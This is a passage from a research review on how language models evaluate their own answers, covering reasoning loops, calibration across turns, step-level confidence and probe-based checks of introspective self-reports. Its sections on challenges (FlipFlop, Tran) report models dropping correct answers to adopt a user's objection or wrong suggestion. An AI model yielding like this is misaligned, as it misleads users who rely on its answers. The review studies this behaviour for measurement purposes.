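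Part of the drop follows from the definitions, since problem statements normally come early and conclusions late. The analysis also covers only traces that ended correctly. A model may start checking once it settles on any answer, so the shift may not depend on the answer being correct. Comparing it with the shift in incorrect traces, measured from the point where the answer settles, would help test this.

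The labels are also noisy. GPT-4o-mini assigned them, and when it labelled the same 1,000 steps five times, its agreement with itself beyond chance (kappa) was 0.78. Its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o, and 0.46 and 0.39 with two open models. No humans checked the labels. As with semantic entropy, grouping errors can raise the result. If a trace contains ten verifications and the labeller mislabels two of them, each as a different type, the step-type entropy is 0.64 nats when it should be 0. Comparing the variety of steps between rounds therefore also requires measuring the noise floor of the labelling.

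### How loops begin

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies traces that never escape from a loop. Its benchmark has 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, including long division to many digits, logic puzzles and paradoxes. In a numerical loop the model repeats digits, and in a statement loop it repeats sentences.

Statement loops occurred mostly in models trained to reason at length. They appeared in 10.4% of traces for the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, compared with 1.7% for its base version, and in 44.9% for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. None of the instruction-tuned models exceeded 2.9%. Numerical loops were common in all kinds of open model. The commercial models looped less, with total rates of 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when their reasoning modes were on. These rates come from tasks chosen to provoke loops, with an instruction not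 to skip any step. On two ordinary benchmarks, most of the models looped in fewer than 5% of traces, and many never did.

Duan and colleagues found that meaning repeats before wording does. They represented each sentence by its average internal activation, sorted the sentences of a trace into 200 clusters and followed the path from cluster to cluster. In the statement loop they plotted, the path began to cycle through the same clusters before the sentences repeated word for word. A program that only searches for identical text would therefore detect the loop late. Clusters are only a rough measure of meaning, though. Sentences may share a cluster because they have the same form, and any trace with more than 200 sentences must reuse some clusters.

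Once the loop began, next-token entropy dropped towards 0, and the activations for the same word in successive repetitions became almost identical. Duan and colleagues explain this with attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The models they studied attended mainly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Repetitive recent text makes the same continuation more likely, which adds more repetition. This explanation fits the measurements, but the researchers did not alter attention to see whether the loops stopped.

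Low entropy in a loop can easily be mistaken for confidence. The model assigns high probability to its next word because it has just written that word several times, even if it never gives an answer. Answer entropy can mislead in the same way. If all five continuations run on without an answer and the experimenter counts "no answer" as an outcome, the entropy is 0. If the experimenter discards them, the step disappears from the trajectory. The share of continuations without an answer is best reported separately.

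### Warning signs at equal length

Loops often followed sentences that expressed doubt about the work so far and began another attempt, typically starting with "But" or "Wait". Long traces contain more of these words anyway, so a simple count would not show that they predict a loop. Duan and colleagues compared stretches of fixed length in 50 traces with loops and 50 without. The words were most frequent, and received the largest share of attention, in the stretch just before the repetition began. Using fixed stretches rules out the simplest effect of length, but these words may also become more common towards the end of any long trace, so the fairest comparison is with a stretch at the same point in a trace that does not loop.

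Duan and colleagues also built an early warning for statement loops, though it uses activations and not words. A classifier gives each sentence a score x for how much it resembles a loop, and the system adds up the scores that exceed a normal level r:

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − r)

With r = 0.2, scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give sums of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2. The system raises an alarm once the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it detected 64% to 76% of loops, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of traces without a loop. The test sets contained similar numbers of traces with and without loops, but Qwen3-8B entered statement loops in about 10% of the benchmark's tasks. At that frequency, the same detection and false alarm rates would mean that only about one alarm in five was correct.

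Belkhiter and colleagues used a different method to test a text-based signal at equal length. They stopped the reasoning when the ratio R had stayed below a threshold for five steps, then asked for an answer. On standard benchmarks, this saved 20% to 50% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition problems, it saved less and reduced accuracy by 4% to 14%. They then compared it with stopping after a fixed number of tokens. At similar token counts, the two methods were about equally accurate, and any advantage for the fixed limit was at most 2 to 4 points. Unlike the ratio, the fixed limit requires knowing in advance how long a model's traces usually are on a given test. But the types of step added little to length as a guide to when further reasoning had become unproductive.

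## Checking self-evaluations against correct answers

Entropy, flip rates and drift don't show whether a model's evaluations are right. An experimenter can check this if the questions have an answer key. One check at the start isn't enough, because confidence and accuracy can change separately from round to round.

### Scoring each round

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, rates its confidence in every answer at 0.90 and gets 70 right. The experimenter asks it to reconsider, and it keeps every answer but raises every rating to 0.95. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.20 to 0.25, and the Brier score worsens from 0.250 to 0.273. AUROC stays at 0.5 because all the ratings are equal. A test for change would detect a clear rise in confidence, but the model has only become more overconfident.

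Usually some answers change too, so the experimenter has to label the answers again in every round, without looking at the ratings or the earlier labels. If 15 of the right answers had become wrong and 5 of the wrong ones right, accuracy would be 0.60 and the gap 0.35, but the experimenter would miss this by reusing the labels from the first round.

Both rounds should also cover the same questions. Suppose the model gives no readable rating for 20 answers in the second round, and 15 of those answers are wrong. Accuracy on the other 80 is 65/80, or 0.81, so the gap seems to shrink from 0.20 to 0.14. On the 80 questions with a rating in both rounds, the gap grows from 0.09 to 0.14.

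*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) introduces ECE@T, the calibration error at turn T of a conversation, and reports that calibration deteriorates when a user tries to persuade the model over several turns. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) adds a second criterion, that confidence should rise as the user supplies one hint after another. Widely used confidence methods did poorly on both criteria.

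### Challenging a model's answer

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, an early one that checked models' answers for correctness both before and after a challenge. Ten models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered classification questions and then received one of five challenges, such as "Are you sure?". Across 67,640 conversations, the paper reports that the models changed 46% of their answers on average and that accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

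All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. If keeping an answer counts as high confidence and changing it as low confidence, the AUROC is 0.5 + (0.303 − 0.104)/2 = 0.60. The same calculation gives values between 0.51 and 0.62 for the ten models. GPT-4's accuracy still fell because about 88% of its original answers were right, so it changed more right answers than wrong ones.

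The wording of the challenge strongly affected how often the model changed its answer. It did so in 23.5% of cases after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and in 57.3% after "I don't think so, are you sure?" But three of the seven tasks had only two fixed labels, so telling the model that its answer was wrong also told it which answer to give instead. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of receiving a different answer.

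### What the user does and what the user supplies

Tran separated these effects by keeping the first turn the same in all versions of a conversation and varying only the user's second message. Tran described each message by what the user did (ask again, agree or object) and by the answer it contained, if any. The main test used Qwen2.5-7B and 200 TriviaQA questions, of which the model initially answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly.

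| User's second message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Objects, gives no answer | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Objects and gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

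An objection without an answer made the model's answers unstable but rarely corrected them. Giving the model the correct answer repaired most errors, and adding an objection made little difference. Across the twelve combinations of model and question set that Tran tabulates, an objection with the correct answer repaired 48 to 116 of 200 answers, while asking again repaired 0 to 11.

A gain in accuracy after such a message mostly shows that the model adopted the answer it received. On two of the question sets, 70% to 91% of the repaired answers from the Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3-8B repeated the user's answer word for word.

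Outside evidence worked in a similar way. When an answer was still wrong after one repeat request, Tran inserted the top-ranked sentence from a search of the documents accompanying the question. Across four models, this corrected 90 of 111 errors when the sentence contained the answer and 20 of 330 when it did not. Sentences chosen because they lacked the answer reduced accuracy on previously right answers from 100% to between 30% and 78%. In the running example, the encyclopaedia passage would probably help only if it contained the answer.

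Qwen2.5-7B was not very selective when given the option to abstain. It abstained on 94% of the answers that had stayed wrong, but also on 62% of those that had stayed right, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.66.

### Four confidence signals on the same conversations

Tran computed four signals from the same transcripts: verbalized confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and a probe. The probe is a linear classifier that Tran trained to predict from activations whether the model's first answer was right. Tran used the same probe, without retraining, on the second turn. The average changes from the first turn to the second were as follows.

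| User's second message | Verbalized confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Objects and gives the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Some of these averages hide large changes. When the user gave the correct answer, P(True) rose by 0.15 on answers that went from wrong to right and fell by 0.41 on answers that went from right to wrong, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

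The signals also differed in calibration and discrimination. Tran scored them on conversations in which the user argued for a wrong answer, using the 195 questions that had a readable confidence rating at both turns.

| Signal | ECE, first turn | ECE, second turn | AUROC, first turn | AUROC, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
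| Probe, tested on new questions | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Calibration appeared to improve under pressure when measured with verbalized confidence alone, and to worsen when measured with sequence likelihood alone. The improvement is misleading. Mean verbalized confidence was 0.28 at the first turn, when accuracy was 0.59, and 0.10 at the second, when accuracy was 0.44, so the model was underconfident by 0.31 and then by 0.34. ECE can never be smaller than this overall gap, but it also counts errors in opposite directions, which cancel out in the gap. ECE fell because nearly all the remaining errors were ratings that were too low.

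AUROC must also be compared carefully between turns, because the set of right answers changed. Computing it separately for the answers whose correctness stayed the same would show how much of the change in AUROC comes from the signal and how much from the answers that flipped. P(True) held up best in this test, which covers only one model, one question set and one kind of message.

### Results that held only for Qwen2.5-7B

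Qwen2.5-7B's verbalized confidence fell after all four messages on each of its six question sets. No other model family showed this pattern. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, verbalized confidence rose after all four messages.

The probe result also proved less general on new questions. On answers that stayed wrong, the probe's average score rose after a repeat request in all 24 combinations of model and question set. Tran suggests that the probe tracks whether the model keeps an answer rather than whether the answer is true. However, these probes were scoring questions they had been trained on. A probe that has memorised its training examples scores their wrong answers near 0, so almost any change in the activations can only raise the score. When Tran tested the probes on new questions, the score still rose in Qwen2.5-7B (0.32) and Llama-3-8B (0.20), but it fell in Mistral-7B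 and Phi-4.

The signals also disagreed in follow-up tests on four other models, though not in exactly the same pattern. Sequence likelihood rose after a repeat request in all but Mistral-7B, and P(True) stayed within 0.03 of its first value. Most of the study is exploratory. Tran registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. One was that verbalized confidence would rise when the user argued for a wrong answer, but it fell by 0.17.

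### Confidence at the step where reasoning goes wrong

A confidence rating after the final answer may come too late to prevent an error from affecting later steps. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to rate their confidence after every step of a mathematical solution, both in that step and in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each solution without seeing the ratings. The study focused on problems that a model solved only some of the time, which yielded 2,017 solutions with an error.

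The models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9% at the first error, and between 95.5% and 100% in error-free solutions to the same set of problems. Confidence dropped by at least 10 points at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's first errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models'. Some of Llama's drops were ordinary fluctuation, since drops this large also occurred at 4.1% of comparable correct steps.

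Step position makes discrimination hard to measure. Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, so later steps were more likely to be off track. Step number alone predicted which steps were off track with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. A model whose confidence fell slightly at every step, right or wrong, would therefore seem to detect errors. To remove this effect, Theron compared only steps with the same number and averaged the results. The AUROC for confidence in the solution so far was then between 0.500 and 0.561, close to chance.

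The models also failed to account for how uncertainty accumulates across steps. If a model is 95% confident in each of eight steps, given that the previous ones are right, its confidence in the whole chain should be 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The models gave nearly the same number for the whole solution as for the latest step. At the first error, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in the solution was 9 points higher than its step ratings implied.

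The models may have had information about their errors that these results don't capture. Theron recorded only the written percentages, which can hide smaller changes, and did not compare them with token probabilities or with the models' judgements of the same steps in a fresh conversation. The study also included no models trained to reason at length.

### Inserting doubt

Theron then cut off solutions right after the first error, replaced both ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron did the same with correct partial solutions to measure the effect of unfounded doubt.

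| Model | Correct in the end, after an error (95% → 10%) | Correct in the end, after sound steps (95% → 10%) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 45% |

Inserting the low rating fixed some errors in every model but also spoiled some correct work. The last column shows what share of an outside monitor's flags, which mark steps as wrong, must be correct for inserting the rating to help overall. For Llama, a correct flag gains 10.2 points and a false one loses 13.0, so the break-even share is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. The figures for Phi-4 are the least certain because only 25 problems met the selection criteria.

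Both effects grew for Llama when the prompt also told it to re-examine its work whenever its rating fell below 50%. The low rating then raised the share of errors it repaired from 16.6% to 32.5% and reduced the share of correct work that stayed correct from 76.2% to 53.4%. When its rating was low, Llama reconsidered its work almost regardless of whether there was an error to fix, using words such as "wait" or "recalculate" in 92.3% of its continuations after an error and 91.7% after correct steps.

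Theron concludes that self-correction fails mainly because the models don't notice their errors. The confidence ratings support this, but the models also had limited success in repairing errors. Even with the low rating and the extra instruction, no model reached the right answer in more than 38.5% of continuations after an error.

### Confidence before and after the model voices doubt

Reasoning models often write such doubts without anyone inserting them. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether confidence falls when a model writes one. The researchers studied Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images, and VL-Calibration-4B, a version of it trained further to improve its confidence ratings. They searched the reasoning for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", cut the text just before the phrase and again after the sentence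 that followed, and measured the expected confidence rating for the final answer at both points.

Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one. It did not decrease systematically in either model. In one example, the original model's output contained six expressions of doubt, a wrong answer and a confidence rating of 9 out of 10.

However, a decrease is not always the right response. If the model writes "Wait, I made a mistake" about an earlier attempt, the correction may make its final answer more likely to be right. A sentence can also raise a doubt and settle it. The test would be more informative if the cases were sorted by whether the doubt concerned the final answer and whether that answer was right.

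The training improved the usual scores. On average over ten benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.43 to 0.12 and AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.76. But Yang, Han and colleagues argue that the new ratings don't depend on the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible rather than hidden, average confidence was 0.043 higher for the original model and 0.012 lower for the trained one.

The difference in average confidence with and without reasoning is a weak test of whether the reasoning affects the ratings. If a model is well calibrated in both conditions, its average confidence equals its accuracy in both, so the difference is 0 even if the reasoning strongly affects individual ratings. This is another instance of the martingale property. The average absolute difference between paired ratings would be a better measure.

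Their other test, which is more persuasive, replaces part of the reasoning, the description of the image or the answer with a correct or a faulty version. On average, confidence was only 0.059 higher for the correct version before the training and 0.053 higher after it. A model's ratings can therefore be informative across many questions, perhaps because they reflect how hard each question is, but barely change when its work on one of them contains a mistake.

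### Evidence that stated confidence can be informative

Other studies give more favourable results. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length are better calibrated than ordinary ones and that their calibration improves as they reason. Ordinary models also improved on both question sets tested when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning. This doesn't contradict Theron's results, since the models Theron tested weren't trained to reason at length and rated their confidence in the middle of short solutions.

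Reasoning can improve one signal and damage another. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared several signals in models that answer questions about images, with and without reasoning. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it made the probability of the answer's tokens worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They explain that once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the final answer only repeats it. In one example, a model reasons its way to "3 inches" when the correct answer is 2, and the probability of "3 inches" rises because the reasoning text implies it. The same effect may explain why sequence likelihood rose in Tran's conversations when the model repeated an earlier answer.

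Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable and often improved with reasoning, while the models' own yes-or-no judgements gave mixed results. For models that reason before they answer, sampling is therefore a safer way to measure uncertainty than token probabilities.

Training can also make stated confidence more informative. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had two small models solve each GSM8K training problem ten times. They used the share of correct solutions as the target confidence and trained the models only on that number.

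| Model and test | AUROC before → after | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.47 → 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 0.54 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.19 → 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.38 → 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.17 → 0.11 |

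The gains carried over to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but much less to the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500. Some of the improvement in calibration on MATH-500 came from more accurate answers. Llama's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%, which could account for about half of the drop in ECE if the model was overconfident at every level of confidence.

The target confidence is the same for all ten solutions to a problem, so the training teaches the model to recognise hard problems rather than bad solutions. Kadavath and colleagues noted a similar flaw in their training targets for P(IK). The flaw matters for repeated self-evaluation, where the question stays the same but the answer may change. An experimenter can test for it by sampling several answers to each question and computing the AUROC within questions, as Theron did within step positions. If the AUROC is near 0.5,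 the confidence can help decide which questions to check but not which round's answer to keep.

### Agreement between writing and evaluating

The calibration results above come mostly from small open models. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied ten larger ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but measured agreement instead of confidence. They asked each model to produce something with a certain property and then to judge or use what it had produced. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the new question. Twelve tests of this kind covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule.

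The scores are adjusted for chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no test, agreement in 80% of cases gives (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 when it had to produce a valid example of a concept and later recognise it, but only 0.13 (standard error 0.16) on "none of the above". When 200 of the tests were rerun five times each, 92% of runs gave the most common result for that test, so the low scores are not mainly noise.

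If the two outputs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The model may have rewritten the question badly and then solved the rewritten version correctly.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared these scores with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher agreement reproduced more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam. The coefficient of 1.12 means that a model with agreement 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. The evidence is modest (p = 0.036) because the comparison included only ten models. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept (p = 0.66).

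One of the twelve tests accounts for much of the link between models. It checks whether a model endorses its own answer when the reasoning behind it is incomplete, so a model can score well by being uncritical. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. On this evidence, an experimenter can't use agreement between writing and evaluating to decide which outputs to trust, and still needs an outside check when agreement is high.

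### When the labels are wrong

All these scores depend on correctness labels, which contain errors. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and the confidence ratings have a true AUROC of 0.80. A judge marks 10% of the right answers as wrong and 10% of the wrong answers as right, regardless of the ratings. The judge counts 63 + 3 = 66 answers as right, so measured accuracy drops from 0.70 to 0.66. If average confidence is 0.90, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.20 to 0.24. The measured AUROC falls to 0.72 because each group, labeled right or labeled wrong, now contains some answers that belong in the other.

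Errors that depend on the ratings can have the opposite effect. If a judge sees that a model is 95% sure and becomes more lenient, confident answers will look more accurate than they are, and AUROC will rise. Hiding the ratings from the judge prevents this.

Scoring errors that differ between rounds can look like a change in the model. Tran counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name, so "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" got credit when the right answer was Edward Hopper. Such replies are more likely after a user has proposed a name. With this scoring, a note containing the correct answer appeared to repair 71% of Mistral-7B's persistent errors. When a language model graded the full replies, the figure was 25%. Matching can also miss correct answers. At least 80% of the answers that seemed to go from right to wrong after the user gave the correct answer were matching errors,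 probably including most of the 15 in the earlier table.

The labeling method can change whether a hypothesis passes. Tran predicted in advance that no message without an answer would repair 15% or more of the persistent errors. For one such message to Llama-3-8B, there were 15 repairs among 160 errors (9%) by name matching, but 24 (exactly 15%, which reached the limit) by judge models' labels. According to the same judge labels, nine of those 24 answers had been right all along, and excluding all such cases left 15 repairs among 149 errors, or 10%.

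Theron's judge found the exact step of the first error in 85 of 100 test solutions that contained one. The judge's mistakes are too few to explain the flat ratings. If confidence fell by 10 points at each error and the judge missed the step 15% of the time, the measured drop would still be about 8.5 points, but the largest average drop for any model was 1.0 point.

To correct for labelling errors, the experimenter can have people label a random sample of answers from each round and compare the results with the judge's labels. If the judge recognises a share s of the right answers and a share c of the wrong ones, then

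true accuracy = (measured accuracy + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, s and c are both 0.9, so the formula gives (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.70, the true value. The experimenter should estimate s and c separately for each round, because replies to a challenge are often longer and harder to label than first answers.

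## Checking self-reports against the model's internal states

Self-reports have no answer key, so researchers have compared them with three substitutes: the state that a probe reads from the model's activations, a state that the experimenter plants in the model, and the model's later behaviour.

### What can stand in for an answer key

A happiness probe is a direction in the space of a model's activations. To find it, researchers record the activations while the model writes cheerful replies and while it writes sad ones, then subtract the sad average from the cheerful average. To compute the probe score, they multiply each number in an activation by the matching number in the direction and add the products. If activations had only two numbers, an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.8, 0.6) would give a score of 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2.

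A probe can measure a model's activations at any point in a conversation without asking the model anything. A high score on a happiness probe shows that the activations resemble those associated with cheerful text, but not that the model is in a happy state. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that track whichever emotion concept is relevant at a given point in the conversation. The probe might therefore score high because a user shared good news. The model may also not use the direction the probe measures when it rates itself.

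Experimenters can deal with that last problem by planting a state through steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations. In the example, adding it once changes the activations to (2.8, 1.6) and raises the score from 2.2 to 3.2. If the self-report then changes as predicted, it depends on that direction. Because the experimenter knows what was added, they can also check whether some reports are correct. But planted states may differ from any that arise in normal use, so a model that reports them correctly may still be wrong about the states it normally has.

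Researchers can check a self-report against the model's later behaviour, which matters in its own right and can be observed without access to activations. However, the two can agree for reasons unrelated to introspection, for example because training shaped both in the same way.

Some questions about a model's internal states have exact answers. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, uses models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and asks questions such as which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess is right one time in 256. Other questions ask for the probability the model gave to the next token, or the entropy of its predictions. Ordinary training doesn't expose models to these quantities, so they can't report them accurately, but Geiping found that further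 training could teach them to. He argues that probes lack such an objective standard, because a probe is itself an interpretation fitted to data. His questions avoid that problem, but a model that answers them correctly may still be wrong about its happiness.

### Two studies of the same kind of rating

The first results with probes looked favourable. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) studied LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model, in 40 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After each turn, the model rated its wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity in a side branch of the conversation. The matching probe scores were taken from the model's reply before the rating question. Correlations between ratings and probe scores ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. Martorell concluded that numerical self-reports were a viable way to track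 a model's emotive states.

*Don't Ask*, the later study by Martorell and Bianchi, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It covered eight models from three families: LLaMA with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations. Sixty topics were everyday matters, and the other 40 were meant to bring out one end of a concept. For example, a rejected job application was meant to bring out low wellbeing.

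To build each probe, the researchers had the model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite system prompts, such as a happy one and a sad one for wellbeing. To check the probes, they steered pairs of replies in opposite directions and had another language model judge which sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. It chose the expected reply in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and concept. They also gave the models opposite instructions mid-conversation, such as to reply as happily or as sadly as possible, and read the probe after removing the instruction. The probe scores differed in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant for 31.

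These two checks show that the probes respond to how a reply sounds. Both used deliberately produced extremes, so they are weaker evidence that the probes respond to the small fluctuations of an ordinary conversation.

Martorell and Bianchi then compared three readings. The first is the average score over the model's last reply before the rating question. The second comes from the first token of its answer to that question. The third comes from the first token of the model's next reply in the original conversation, which did not include the question.

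### Ratings rose while most probe scores fell

The table gives averages over the eight models. The association is how many standard deviations (SD) the rating rises when the probe score rises by one SD, after adjusting for the average trend over turns.

| Concept | Rating, turn 1 to 10 (points) | Probe, turn 1 to 10 (SD) | Association before the question | Association after the question | Shift caused by the question (SD) |
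|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2.8 |
| Interest | +0.86 | −0.51 | 0.02 | 0.27 | −5.3 |
| Focus | +0.46 | −0.33 | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.1 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 | +0.64 | 0.03 | 0.09 | +3.0 |

The models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose over the conversation, while the matching probe scores fell. Only impulsivity rose on both measures, except in Qwen, whose probe scores for interest and focus also rose.

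When the researchers left out the first turn, the fall in wellbeing shrank from 0.63 to 0.17 SD, and the fall in focus was no longer significant. Part of the apparent drift may therefore reflect a difference between first replies and later ones.

Even with the trend removed, the probe before the question explained only 2.0% of the variance in ratings within conversations, averaged over the 13 combinations of model and concept with a significant positive association. After the question, it explained 13.6%, averaged over 19 such combinations. Including only significant results inflates both figures. Over all 32 combinations, the averages were 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it.

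The disagreement with the earlier study is hard to explain. For the same LLaMA model, the associations measured before the question were between 0.01 and 0.06 in the second study, and none was significant. Pooling may explain part of the difference. The earlier correlations combined all conversations and turns, so a cheerful topic could raise both the rating and the probe score even if the rating didn't track changes within a conversation. But the conversations and the probe formula also changed. In this model, the interest probe's score rose over the conversation in the first study and fell in the second. Probes with the same name can evidently give opposite trends, so an experimenter should build several before treating any of them as the standard.

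### The question changes the state

Asking the rating question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 SD from its value at the point where the model would otherwise have begun its next reply. The content of the question made little difference. Questions about how happy the user seemed, how long the last reply was or how formal it was caused shifts of similar size and, on average, in the same direction.

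The shift also replaced most of the earlier differences between conversations. Scores at the start of one reply correlated with those at the start of the next at 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the concept. Scores after a rating question correlated with those for the undisturbed next reply at only 0.00 to 0.17. Asking how the model had felt while writing its last response raised the association with the earlier state by at most 0.05.

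All of these questions included an instruction to reply with only a number. The shift could therefore come from the format, since writing one digit is a different task from giving advice about houseplants. An arithmetic question with the same instruction would test this, as would a rating question that allowed a full sentence. If the format is responsible, the shift is weak evidence about emotion, but a reading taken at the rating question would still be a poor guide to the model's state earlier in the conversation.

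The ratings were more closely associated with the state measured after the question. For wellbeing, the association was 0.33, compared with 0.07 when the researchers read the wellbeing probe after the question about length instead. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the model computes the probabilities of the digits from its activations at exactly this token, so some association is expected. The association also varied widely. It reached 0.88 for interest in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA but was not significant in 13 of the 32 combinations.

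Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating's association with the probe for its own concept to its strongest association with any of the other three probes, and concluded that the ratings do not single out one affective state. A rise in reported happiness may therefore reflect a change in interest, or something more general, such as how positively the model responds to any question about itself.

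### Steering shows that the ratings use these directions

The researchers steered the models along the probed directions while asking for ratings, because correlations alone can't show whether the ratings depend on those directions. Moving from the low to the high setting raised the wellbeing rating by 2.1 points on average and the other ratings by 0.9 to 1.0. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two.

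Any large change to a model's internal states might move a rating, so the researchers also steered the two smallest LLaMA models along 20 random directions of equal size. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity each moved their rating more than any random direction did, but seven random directions moved the wellbeing rating more than the wellbeing probe did. In the 1-billion-parameter model, only the wellbeing probe moved its rating more than every random direction did. Without this control, some of the smaller effects would have looked like evidence about emotion.

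The effect of steering also depended on its timing. In the 3-billion-parameter model, steering only the last reply barely changed the ratings, although it moved the probe score by 9 to 16 SD. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. The reports therefore depend mainly on the model's state during the question and answer, rather than the preceding state that the experimenter wanted to know about. This qualifies the earlier study, which steered along the same kinds of direction and counted the predicted change in ratings as confirmation that the reports depended on the model's state.

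Self-reports about other things may work differently. Martorell and Bianchi cite a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which models formed a representation of their confidence while answering and held it until someone asked. Martorell and Bianchi also tested only models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, run in compressed form, and larger models may give better reports.

### Four criteria for introspection

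Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out what a report must satisfy to count as introspective.

1. Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but training could have taught it that sentence.
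3. Internality: the influence does not pass through text the model has already written. A model that reads its own gloomy replies and concludes that it is sad does not meet this criterion.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents a fact about its state before reporting it. If an experimenter pushes a model towards the word "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything beforehand.

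The steering results in *Don't Ask* are evidence of grounding. They don't establish internality, because each rating followed a conversation containing the model's own replies, and the model could have judged its happiness from their tone. Lindsey's experiments test for internality by inserting a state that appears nowhere in the text.

### Injecting a concept

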